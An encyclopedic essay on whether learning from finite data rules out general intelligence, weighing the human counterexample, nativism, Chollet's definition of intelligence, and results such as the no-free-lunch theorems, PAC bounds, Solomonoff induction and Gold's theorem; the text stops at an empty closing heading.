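# Whether finite experience rules out general intelligence: human learning and the limits of data

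## The claim that finite data limits intelligence, and the human counterexample

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), the finite-data argument is that an AI system that learns from limited data can never be generally intelligent, because the world will always produce situations that the data left out. The usual reply, the human counterexample, is that people are generally intelligent even though they also learn from the finite experience of a single life. Defenders of the argument most often answer that children bring rich innate structure to their experience, meaning features of mind that they do not have to learn, from specific knowledge to wiring, drives and rules for learning.

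That answer connects AI to an old dispute in philosophy and psychology. Nativists hold that much human knowledge depends on innate structure specific to subjects such as language or number. Empiricists attribute most of it to general learning mechanisms and rich experience. How much finite data limits a machine depends partly on which side is right about people and partly on how engineers build and train the machine.

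### How a language model learns

Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pre-training, developers run the model through an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (units on average somewhat shorter than an English word). At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, writes the penalty at each point as −log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and about 6.9 if it gave it one in a thousand. The training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower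 the total penalty.

Developers then train the model on curated examples of good answers, using the same penalty. Next they train it by reward, which shifts the model towards answers that earn a high score, while a second term in the formula limits how far it moves from its earlier version. Afterwards the parameters normally stay fixed, but a user can still put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model will often do the task. Researchers call this in-context learning, though they disagree about how much learning it involves. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by the AI researcher François Chollet, treats it as retrieval, in which the model fetches and reuses a small text-processing routine that it memorised during training.

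### What a learner adds to its data

Data alone never determine how to generalise from them. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may expect 16, because each number is double the last. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. The no-free-lunch theorems give this point its general mathematical form. A learner's inductive bias, or prior, is whatever makes it favour one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Part of a person's inductive bias comes from innate structure, while a neural network's comes from the layout of the network, the training procedure and the form in which engineers present the data.

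A bias that suits the world makes a learner sample-efficient, meaning it needs little data to reach a given level of performance. How well it does on new problems depends on where they come from. In statistics, a distribution is the source of a set of examples, together with the probability of each. A task is out of distribution when examples like it were absent or very rare in training. Chollet's textbook gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data contained no such sofas.

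### Two senses of general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to handle, or quickly learn, a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A system can have one of these abilities without the other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions partly by whether they concern what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. OpenAI's charter is an example of the first kind, because it refers to autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

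Chollet proposed the best-known definition of intelligence in the learning sense in 2019. It defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in the wording still used by ARC Prize, a foundation he helped set up. The measure accounts for the system's priors, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from what it has met. His textbook describes the same quantity as a ratio between the range of new situations a system can handle and the information it started with, whether learned or innate. Of two systems with equal skill, the one that reached it with less data and less built-in knowledge counts as more intelligent. Chollet discounts raw skill because developers can raise it by supplying more data. With nearly unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar stored case and copies the answer could play video games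 better than any person.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, raises doubts about whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but also acknowledges that efficient learning is plainly one manifestation of it.

Current language models are general, or close to it, if judged by breadth, but they fall short if judged by how efficiently they learn. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models generally intelligent had he seen them seven years earlier, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. A prehistoric human would fall short on breadth, being unable to do almost any modern job, but would count as general by efficiency of learning,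 being able to learn a great many of them.

The finite-data argument depends on which sense of intelligence is meant. If intelligence is how much a learner can get out of limited information, then finite data cannot rule it out, because learners need intelligence only when their data are finite.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system learns from a finite body of data.
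2. A system that learns from data can handle only the situations that its data cover.
3. A generally intelligent system can handle an open-ended range of new situations, more than any finite body of data could cover.
4. So an AI system that learns from data cannot be generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows if the word "cover" keeps the same meaning throughout. Premise 1 is true of every learning system anyone has built. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and *Deep Learning with Python* gives one of the clearest defences of it. Chollet describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, and so as a kind of static database that is good at returning things close to what it has stored but often fails elsewhere. He reports that for some months after ChatGPT appeared, it would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the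 trick question in which both weigh one kilo.

Chollet does not extend this to every machine that learns. He says a change came in 2024, when systems began to search or adjust themselves while working on a problem. He puts large models without such methods at around 10 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, his own puzzle test. He puts OpenAI's o3, which also learned from finite data but reasoned at length before answering, at 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with far more computing.

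The word "cover" is also ambiguous. If data cover a situation only when they contain something closely resembling it, premise 3 is plausible, but premise 2 needs an argument, because a learner might combine reusable parts in ways it has never seen. If data cover a situation whenever they contain the parts from which one could make sense of it, premise 2 is nearly a truism, but premise 3 is in doubt, since a finite body of data might well contain all the parts. Chollet believes that everything people meet is a recombination of a fairly small stock of basic elements. This "kaleidoscope hypothesis" would explain how someone from the seventeenth century could describe a jet as a loud metal bird. He adds that no intelligence, however great, could handle a future that had nothing in common with the past. His objection to conventional deep learning is that models gather abstractions but fail to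 recombine them on the spot. Changing the amount of data would not answer this objection, because it concerns the method.

### Who holds it

Some critics argue that finite data limits intelligence because it cannot produce certainty. People know that if one thing is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is always larger than the third. These critics say that learning from examples drives the error rate towards zero but would need infinitely many examples to reach it, so knowledge of this kind must come from deduction or from the genes. This only weakly supports the claim that finite data rules out general intelligence. A learner can handle an open-ended range of tasks while making occasional mistakes, as people do. A learner that considers only a few candidate rules may also find the exact one after a handful of examples.

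Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that present models succeed because people have already done the hard part by choosing the problem, the representation, the network's layout and the training data, leaving the machine to adjust parameters. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". In his view, a model can solve a problem if its training text contains patterns it can paraphrase, and otherwise it cannot.

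Roitblat's example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. One could try arrangements more or less for ever, or notice that every domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no arrangement will work. Roitblat thinks current models can reproduce this insight because people have published it, but could not produce an equivalent one for a problem nobody has solved. He also writes that general intelligence may be achievable with inventions nobody has made yet. So he accepts something like premise 2 for present systems but makes no claim about learners in general.

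Eric Holloway makes a stronger claim, which does not depend on data being finite. In Mind Matters' *Could AI think like a human, given infinite resources?* he argues that even an AI with infinite data could not match the inferences a person draws from finite data. He believes the mind is a "halting oracle", something that can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do. Holloway imagines an AI that has unlimited storage and can freeze the rest of the world while it thinks. It runs its candidate programs but can never tell whether the ones still running will finish, so the world stays frozen forever. The argument depends on the mind being a halting oracle, which Holloway assumes in what he calls an off-the-cuff answer. That assumption is hard to reconcile with experience, since for centuries mathematicians could not say whether a simple search for an odd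 perfect number would ever end.

### The human counterexample and the ways out of it

If "a person" replaces "an AI system" in the premises, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that no person is generally intelligent. People have a limited number of waking hours and take in a limited amount through their senses in each. If premise 2 holds for anything that learns from data, it holds for children. A defender of the argument must therefore either accept the conclusion about people or find a difference between people and machines that the premises left out. The counterexample does not establish that any machine is or will be generally intelligent.

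Some writers accept that people lack general intelligence, or something close to it. In *Human ≠ AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Yampolskiy (2020) counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and people don't meet that standard. Narrow AI systems can estimate a patient's age and sex from an image of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, which Yampolskiy thinks an unaided person could not learn to do efficiently. He also quotes Chollet's observation that people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points (the traveling salesperson problem), but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route.

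The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun has argued the same for years, most recently in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their blind spots. The example works better against one sense of generality than the other. Carlsen plays chess less well than a machine, but he learned it, along with a language and the rest of an ordinary education. Chollet would deny that a program that enumerates millions of positions shows much intelligence.

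Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They say brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and under those limits can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. They are right that we learn little about actual people from an ability that needs unlimited memory. But every finite learner can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions, so we can't use their standard to distinguish people from machines either.

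Denying that people have general intelligence defends the finite-data argument but weakens its conclusion. The denial leaves premises 1 and 2 unchanged and sets a stricter standard for "general" in premise 3, which neither people nor machines meet. The conclusion would then be true even if a machine could match people at everything they do. Neither Yampolskiy nor LeCun uses the denial to defend the argument. Yampolskiy expects that a true AGI would surpass people, and LeCun's stated aim is to build machines that adapt better than people do.

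LeCun's most striking example, which Yampolskiy quotes, supports a different answer. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a device that shuffles them at random once and keeps that order for life. He is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as a normal one, even if the shuffle took place in infancy. But the shuffle destroys no information, because every signal still reaches the brain, though at a different place. A learner with no expectations about which fibres lie next to each other would do equally well with or without the shuffle. So if LeCun is right about the outcome, human vision depends on wiring that already suits the layout of the eye.

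The defender can also reply that people do not start blank, and change premise 2 to say that a learner *without suitable built-in structure* can handle only what its data cover. In a well-known argument of this type, the poverty of the stimulus, linguists claim that children know things about their language that their input could not have taught them. The amended argument applies to AI systems only if they lack the right structure, and they do not start blank either. Roitblat's list of human contributions (the types of layer, the connection patterns, the encoding of words as vectors) is largely a list of inductive biases. He refuses to credit the machine with them, and compares it to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish and walks across the line. But people do not design their own visual cortex either, and the source of the structure makes no difference to whether finite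 data suffice. This answer does not settle Roitblat's second worry, which is whether a system can make new structure for itself when a new problem requires it.

Others attribute the difference to how people learn. A child acts on things, asks questions and hears corrections, while a model in pre-training only predicts text that others have written. Thomas develops the idea from the philosophers Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and try to refute them, and David Deutsch, who stresses explanation. When records show two quantities, X and Y, rising and falling together, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something hidden may cause both. All three can produce identical records, but they differ in what happens to Y when someone intervenes to change X. Without further assumptions, even an infinite amount of passive observation could not distinguish them.

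This changes premise 1 from "learns from a finite body of data" to "learns by fitting observations", so the argument no longer depends on finiteness. Thomas says explicitly that theory, not data, holds AI back, and he assumes from the start that people have general intelligence. The contrast with machines is less clear than it looks, because written text contains many reports of experiments, and training by reward lets a model try things and receive a score. Thomas answers that such training only searches a space of hypotheses that the model's architecture fixes in advance, whereas real inquiry enlarges that space. He would still need to show that the same description doesn't apply to a brain, whose anatomy also sets limits.

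### Four claims and what would refute them

People who say that finite data rule out general intelligence may mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not count against another. The strongest is the logical claim that no learner could become generally intelligent from a finite body of data. A single generally intelligent learner with finite experience refutes it, and people are such learners on any ordinary meaning of the words. Someone can keep the claim by raising the standard for "general", as above, but it then becomes irrelevant to whether machines will equal people. Holloway's correspondent quotes Chollet's remark that infinite data would let a "dumb" model solve arbitrarily complex problems, but this doesn't support the claim either, because a cleverer method might not need infinite data.

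The computational claim is that the data may be sufficient, but finding human-level behaviour in them would take infeasibly long. The human case is weaker evidence against this claim than it first appears, because brains have been evolving for more than half a billion years, and a child may inherit the results of a search that no engineer could feasibly repeat. A machine that learned human-level behaviour in a feasible time would refute the claim. If a proof offered for the claim contains an error, the claim could still be true for some other reason.

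Defenders who say that people do not start blank are committed to the built-in structure claim, which holds that finite experience is enough only for a learner that begins with rich, suitable structure. Human learning cannot refute this claim because it is the claim's main example. A learner with weak, generic biases that became general on finite data could refute it. But the claim does not specify how much structure counts as "rich". Every learner has some inductive bias, so a defender can always find structure in a successful machine after the fact. The claim becomes testable if its defenders name the required structure in advance, such as a grasp of objects or grammar, and predict that learners without it will fail.

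The remaining claim is a practical one, that present AI methods need more data than anyone can obtain. Świechowski (2022) made an early version of it in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that deep networks need huge training sets, which nobody can collect for every task, whereas a child can recognise a cat without having seen many. He expressly declined to judge whether AGI is possible. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that training on text alone cannot reach human-level intelligence, because all the public text on the internet carries only about as much information as a small child takes in through its eyes. His claim is narrower still, because it concerns only text, and he proposes training on other kinds of data.

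A system that became general through present methods, using data that exist or that developers can produce, would refute the practical claim. Because methods change, the claim can also be true one year and false a few years later. Whether a given system counts depends on the sense of "general". More data can give a system a wider range of skills, but a system that needs a lot of data for each new skill has not become an efficient learner. Roitblat cautions that a correct answer does not reveal how the system found it, and that a model trained on similar questions may pass a reasoning test by recall. ARC Prize tries to avoid this problem by testing whether a system can adapt to problems that it has not seen and that its developers did not anticipate.

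## What the mathematics of learning says about finite data

The logical claim that no learner could become generally intelligent from finite data covers every possible learner, so mathematicians can examine it without building anything. Several theorems do limit what a learner can get from data, and critics of AI sometimes cite them. The theorems' implications for people and machines depend on assumptions that these critics often leave out.

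### Many rules fit the same data

In 1739 David Hume argued that however often two things have occurred together, we have no reason to infer anything about cases we have not experienced. Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the second implies that emeralds dug up after the date will be blue.

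Which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The second rule seems more complicated to most people because it mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need to mention the date to explain "green". *Limitations*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, gives a version in logic. It starts with three yes/no features, x, y and z, and defines three new ones. Feature a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when exactly one of x and y is true, and c when exactly one of y and z is true. Either set of features can describe all eight possible situations. The rule "y is true" needs only one feature in the first vocabulary, but in the second it needs all three and becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true".

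The textbook's answer is that languages have evolved to be useful, and that people usually record data in a form that makes the useful patterns simple. That is fair, but Goodman's point still holds, because the vocabulary then carries information that the data do not. A child and a neural network shown the same emeralds both need some way to favor green over grue.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

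*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule classifies each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose someone tastes five of the eight kinds. Then 2³ = 8 rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the other three. For each untasted kind, four of these rules make it tasty and four do not, so any prediction about it is right under half of the rules. Averaged over the eight rules, the taster gets one and a half of the three predictions right, the same as by guessing. A taster who looks for patterns does no better on this average than one who predicts the opposite of every pattern.

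David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. If every possible rule counts equally, every learner has an average error of exactly one half on yes/no cases outside its training data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates this odd result with two scientists who choose from the same set of learning methods. The first uses cross-validation, testing each method on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best. The second chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible rules, the two scientists predict new cases equally well.

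The strange conclusion comes from averaging over every rule equally, which assumes in effect that a coin toss settled the label of each case. Nobody can learn the outcome of one coin toss from others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that on this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue. The theorems therefore show that learning fails on average over all logically possible worlds, most of which are noise, but not that it fails in ours.

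Wolpert agrees that his theorems are not a recommendation to count all problems equally. He uses the equal weighting as a tool for comparing methods. He argues that a method's performance depends on how closely its bias is aligned with the problems that actually occur. He adds that knowing the real world is not uniformly random is not enough to determine which method suits it.

A weaker theorem holds without any averaging. Every procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. In one textbook version, for any learner that sees at most half of the possible cases, there is a rule on which its expected error exceeds a quarter but another learner would make no errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as the valid lesson of the theorems. No learner succeeds everywhere, so every learner must have an inductive bias.

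They also limit the theorems to formal procedures that fix a conclusion for every set of data, and they allow that everyday human reasoning may not be such a procedure. But the oatmeal result holds however a person arrives at a guess. A prediction about the three untasted kinds based only on the five tasted ones will be right half the time on average over the eight remaining rules. People do better with real oatmeal because they already know something about food.

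### Is the real world easier than the average world?

We can test this by checking whether real data look like coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million ones have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. For a random string of bits, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter than the string outputs it is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. So the chance that random labels would compress by 100 bits or more is less than one in 10²⁹.

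Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, ran this check on the labels in sets of images and tables. They trained neural networks to predict the labels and used the networks as compressors, counting the size of the network and its code as part of the compressed file. The labels of most sets still shrank far below the size that random labels would need. They also tested whether a bias must be designed for the subject it is applied to. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial layout for such networks to use, yet the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and the researchers could prove guarantees about the networks' accuracy on new cases.

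Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share a kind of simplicity and that neural networks are biased toward it. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences than to complicated ones. If this is right, one fairly generic bias can serve many subjects. That weakens the idea that each subject needs its own specialised structure, though it doesn't establish that a generic bias is enough for everything people do.

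Wolpert objects that arguments from program length simply assume a weighting of possible worlds that favours short programs. Logically he is right, and Hume would have agreed, because a world that has been compressible until now could stop being so tomorrow. But this would ruin human learning as well as machine learning, so the objection does not distinguish between them. The evidence also comes from data sets that somebody thought worth collecting, which probably makes the world look somewhat more regular than it is.

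### How many examples are enough

If a learner has a bias, mathematicians can calculate how much data it needs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard methods as taking two inputs, the data and a model, which is a list of candidate rules that expresses the bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that learning theory can give a justification relative to a model but not an absolute one.

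The simplest such result comes from a branch of the subject that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. Suppose the learner has a finite list H of candidate rules, at least one of which is correct. It sees m examples, each drawn independently from some distribution, and picks any rule on the list that fits all of them. Call a rule bad if it would be wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and fits all m with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

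m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With at least that many examples, the learner's rule will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases, except for a chance δ of having drawn a misleading sample. Setting both ε and δ to 0.01 gives the following numbers.

| Rules on the list | ln\|H\| | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | about 7,400 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | about 70,000 |
| Every possible rule on 100 yes/no inputs | 8.8 × 10²⁹ | 8.8 × 10³¹ |

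The last row is the no-free-lunch situation again. A hundred yes/no inputs allow only about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases, so a learner that rules nothing out would do better to memorise every case than to rely on this guarantee. In the first row, structure narrows the candidates to 2¹⁰⁰ rules. If the correct rule is among them, a learner that has seen 7,400 cases can expect to be right on 99 per cent of new ones. It will have met almost none of these new cases before, assuming that all cases are about equally common. This result is a counterexample to premise 2 of the finite-data argument if "cover" means that the data contain something closely resembling the new case.

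Built-in knowledge and data can also replace each other at a fixed rate. One bit of built-in knowledge halves the list, which saves about 69 examples at ε = 0.01. The 900-bit difference between the first two rows therefore amounts to about 62,000 examples. In the formula, the saving depends only on how much the knowledge rules out, not on its content or source.

But if the correct rule is not on the list, more data will not add it, although some rule on the list may still be a good approximation. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound for this more realistic case. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's error on new examples exceeds its error on the n training examples by no more than √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), where P is the weight the learner gave the rule before seeing any data. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally weighted rules, about 3.5 million examples are needed to keep the difference below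 0.01, fifty times as many as before. But the list can now be infinite. A learner that gives more weight to simpler rules gets a better guarantee when a simple rule fits, even if the learner can also represent very complicated ones. A neural network with many more parameters than training examples can therefore still have a useful guarantee.

All these guarantees apply only to average error on new cases from the same distribution as the training examples, which matters a great deal for general intelligence. If ε is 0.01, the learned rule could be wrong about every case of a kind that makes up half a per cent of the distribution and still meet the guarantee.

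Lattimore and Hutter give a small example of how an unrepresentative sample can mislead a learner. Take the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and let the correct label of each be its first digit. Suppose a learner picks the simplest rule that fits the labels it has seen. If it sees only the first eight strings, whose labels are all 0, it concludes that every label is 0 and gets the other eight wrong. If a coin toss decides which strings it sees, it will very likely find the true rule. (With strings this short, the choice of programming language affects which rule is simplest, but Lattimore and Hutter note that this effect disappears in larger examples.) The learner sees about the same number of examples in both cases, but the random sample very likely includes strings that begin with 1, which show that not every label is 0.

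A learner can still succeed without a guarantee. If it has found the true rule, it will apply that rule correctly even to kinds of cases that never appeared in its data. Someone who understands addition, for example, can add numbers of a size they have never practised on. But the mathematics gives no assurance, from the data alone, that the learner has found the true rule and not one that merely agrees with it on familiar cases. People are in the same position, which is why they can be confidently wrong about places and times unlike their own.

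The formula also leaves out the computation needed to find a rule that fits. Someone who checked 2¹⁰⁰ rules one by one, at a billion a second, would need about 40 trillion years. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between what a body of data implies and what a learner could extract from it in a reasonable time, which can be far less. The sample-size formula concerns only what the data implies, so it is relevant to the logical claim but barely to the computational one.

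### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

So far the learner has needed a list that someone else supplied. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical study of induction, proposed a predictor whose list includes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. As new observations arrive, the predictor discards the programs that predicted something else.

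*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a limit on the predictor's total error. Suppose a fixed program generates the observations, and the shortest such program is K bits long. The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to what happened next. Summed over an infinite future, these errors come to at most K × ln 2, apart from technical constants. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693, so the average error over a million predictions is below one in a thousand.

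The correct program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor always gives the true sequence at least that much probability. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each error makes the product smaller. The errors can't add up to more than K × ln 2, because the product would then fall below 2⁻ᴷ. Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that involve chance. The sum of the expected squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones has a finite limit set by the length of the shortest program for the source.

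This is a strong reply to the logical claim, because the predictor starts without knowledge of any particular subject. It assumes only that some computer program could generate the observations, possibly with the help of random numbers. But it is biased toward short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but the theory allows perverse languages for which that number is enormous. The grue problem therefore arises here too, and the mathematics can only limit its effect. The advantage over chance can also be small. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can do better than guessing when simple problems are more likely in Solomonoff's sense, but they describe this first result as "extremely weak" because it establishes only that the average error is below one half.

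The bound also doesn't specify when the errors will happen. The observations could follow a simple pattern for years and then switch to a complicated one, and the predictor could not prevent the mistakes that follow. How much a finite history helps depends on how much it reveals about the source, and even a single observation can help a great deal. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is in the hundreds of thousands. But after the predictor has seen the picture once, the bound on all future errors is tiny, because the instruction to repeat it is a very short program.

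Unlike present language models, whose parameters normally stay fixed after training, the predictor receives the right answer after every prediction and keeps learning forever. Another difference is that nobody can build it, because calculating its probabilities exactly would require knowing which programs eventually output the observations so far. Some programs run for a very long time before doing so, others run forever without ever doing so, and no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case. One can approximate a probability by running more programs for longer and adding each one's weight when it produces the right output. The total rises towards the correct value, but one never knows how close it is.

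Solomonoff's result therefore shows that a finite stretch of experience can contain enough information to predict well, but not that any physical learner could use that information. A brain can't compute the ideal predictor either. The ideal predictor can serve as a gold standard, as a search of every possible game would for chess, but practical systems have to approximate it.

### Gold's theorem on learning a language

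The best-known theorem about the limits of learning from examples comes from E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). The paper defines a language as a set of sentences and imagines a learner that hears an endless stream of them. The stream includes every sentence of the language at least once, in any order and with any repetitions, and no ungrammatical sentences. After each sentence, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the same correct grammar. A *class* of languages is learnable in this sense if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, for every possible ordering of the sentences.

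Gold proved that no class of languages is learnable in this way if it contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. A learner that succeeds on every finite language will fail on some presentation of an infinite language with the sentences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. That presentation repeats s₁ until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁. The learner must eventually guess this, because an endless repetition of s₁ is a legitimate presentation of that language. The presentation then repeats s₂ until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁ and s₂, and continues in the same way. It includes every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles on the right answer.

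The classes of grammar that linguists usually study, such as the context-free grammars (in which phrases can nest inside phrases), generate all the finite languages and infinitely many infinite ones. So none of these classes is learnable in Gold's sense from correct sentences alone. All of them become learnable if a teacher also supplies ungrammatical sentences, labeled as such.

Parents seldom tell children explicitly that a sentence is ungrammatical, although psychologists disagree about how much children learn when a parent repeats a faulty sentence in corrected form. Many linguists therefore took the theorem as support for innate grammar. They reasoned that if children hear mostly correct sentences, and correct sentences are not enough to pick one language out of so large a class, then children must start with a smaller class. Gold himself suggested this, but he also said that children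 might receive corrections in a way nobody had recognised, or that the order in which they hear sentences might be restricted.

The theorem is a poor fit for the finite-data argument, however, because its learner never runs out of data and fails even though it hears every sentence of the language. It fails because of three strict conditions combined. The learner must find exactly the right language, do so for every language in a huge class, and cope with an opponent who orders the sentences to mislead it.

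Two years later, James Horning changed the last of these conditions in *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969). He assumed that a grammar produces each sentence with a certain probability and that the learner hears a random sample. A learner can then identify probabilistic context-free grammars from correct sentences alone, with probability one in the limit. Gold's opponent could withhold a sentence for as long as he liked, so its absence was not evidence against a grammar. In a random sample, it is. If a grammar would produce a certain kind of sentence one time in a hundred, the chance of not hearing it in 1,000 sentences is about 1 in 23,000, so a learner that has never heard it has good reason to prefer a grammar that excludes it.

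In *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi applied Solomonoff's predictor to language. They proved that an ideal learner can learn to predict sentences, and to judge which are grammatical, from correct examples alone, provided that some computable process produces those examples. The learner's total expected error is finite, including the error of accepting constructions that speakers never use. Like Solomonoff's predictor, however, this learner cannot be computed.

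In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004), the philosopher Kent Johnson argued that cognitive scientists had often misstated the theorem and drawn too much from it. The theorem applies only to classes of languages, since any single language is trivially learnable in Gold's sense by a learner that always guesses it. The theorem also does not apply to a learner that never considers finite languages, and real human languages all appear to be infinite. Excluding finite languages does not by itself make the remaining class learnable, but it shows that a restriction can avoid the theorem without being a detailed grammar. So Gold's theorem supports the modest conclusion that a language learner needs some bias or some useful regularity in its input. Determining whether children's bias is specific to grammar requires evidence about children.

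### A recent argument against general learning

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) infers more broadly from the no-free-lunch theorems that no notion of general learning is independent of a distribution of tasks, and that absolute claims about AGI are undefined rather than false. He proposes a definition that always names the family of tasks, their distribution, the performance measure and the available resources.

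Part of this is sound, since an agent that is competent at one range of tasks may fail at another, and anyone who calls a system general ought to explain which tasks they mean. But even if no learner does well on *every* distribution of tasks, one could still do well on a wide range of those that occur. Majumdar writes that once someone fixes a structured distribution, learning "loses any claim to universality". That is true, but general intelligence, as usually defined, doesn't require universality. Like Yampolskiy and LeCun, he also denies that people are general in any formal sense, so his argument gives no reason to think that machines will fall short of people.

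His added theorems are weaker than his descriptions of them. To prove that generality depends on the distribution, he compares two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. This hardly tests breadth, and it does not ensure that the agent meets his other conditions, such as improving with practice on earlier tasks. He also proves, under the heading "No Distribution-Independent AGI", that an agent's lowest expected score over all distributions on a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task. This does not rule out an agent that does well on every task in the set, and such an agent would do well on every distribution.

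Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy generality. His proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate his definition allows. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail on 5 per cent of tasks, and the agent fails on 1 per cent. The agent would stop meeting the definition only if more than 4 per cent of the probability moved onto tasks it fails. A related theorem, on robustness when tasks are altered, has a similar gap. It treats any failure as a violation, which is correct only if the allowed failure rate is zero.

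Majumdar's result on transfer even supports the opposite view. It concerns an agent that practises on n tasks and is then tested on new ones from the same distribution, with all scores between 0 and 1. The expected difference between its average practice score and its score on new tasks is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the trained agent contains about the particular tasks it practised. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the expected difference is at most 0.1. This guarantees that learning from a finite number of tasks carries over to tasks the agent has never seen. According to the inequality, a small I makes good practice scores more trustworthy, although Majumdar concludes that it makes transfer harder to certify.

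Finally, he argues that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it meets his definition. Even if this holds for agents with limited resources, it limits testing and doesn't show that no agent can meet the definition. Many programs stop, for example, even though no program can decide in general whether other programs stop.

### What follows for the logical claim

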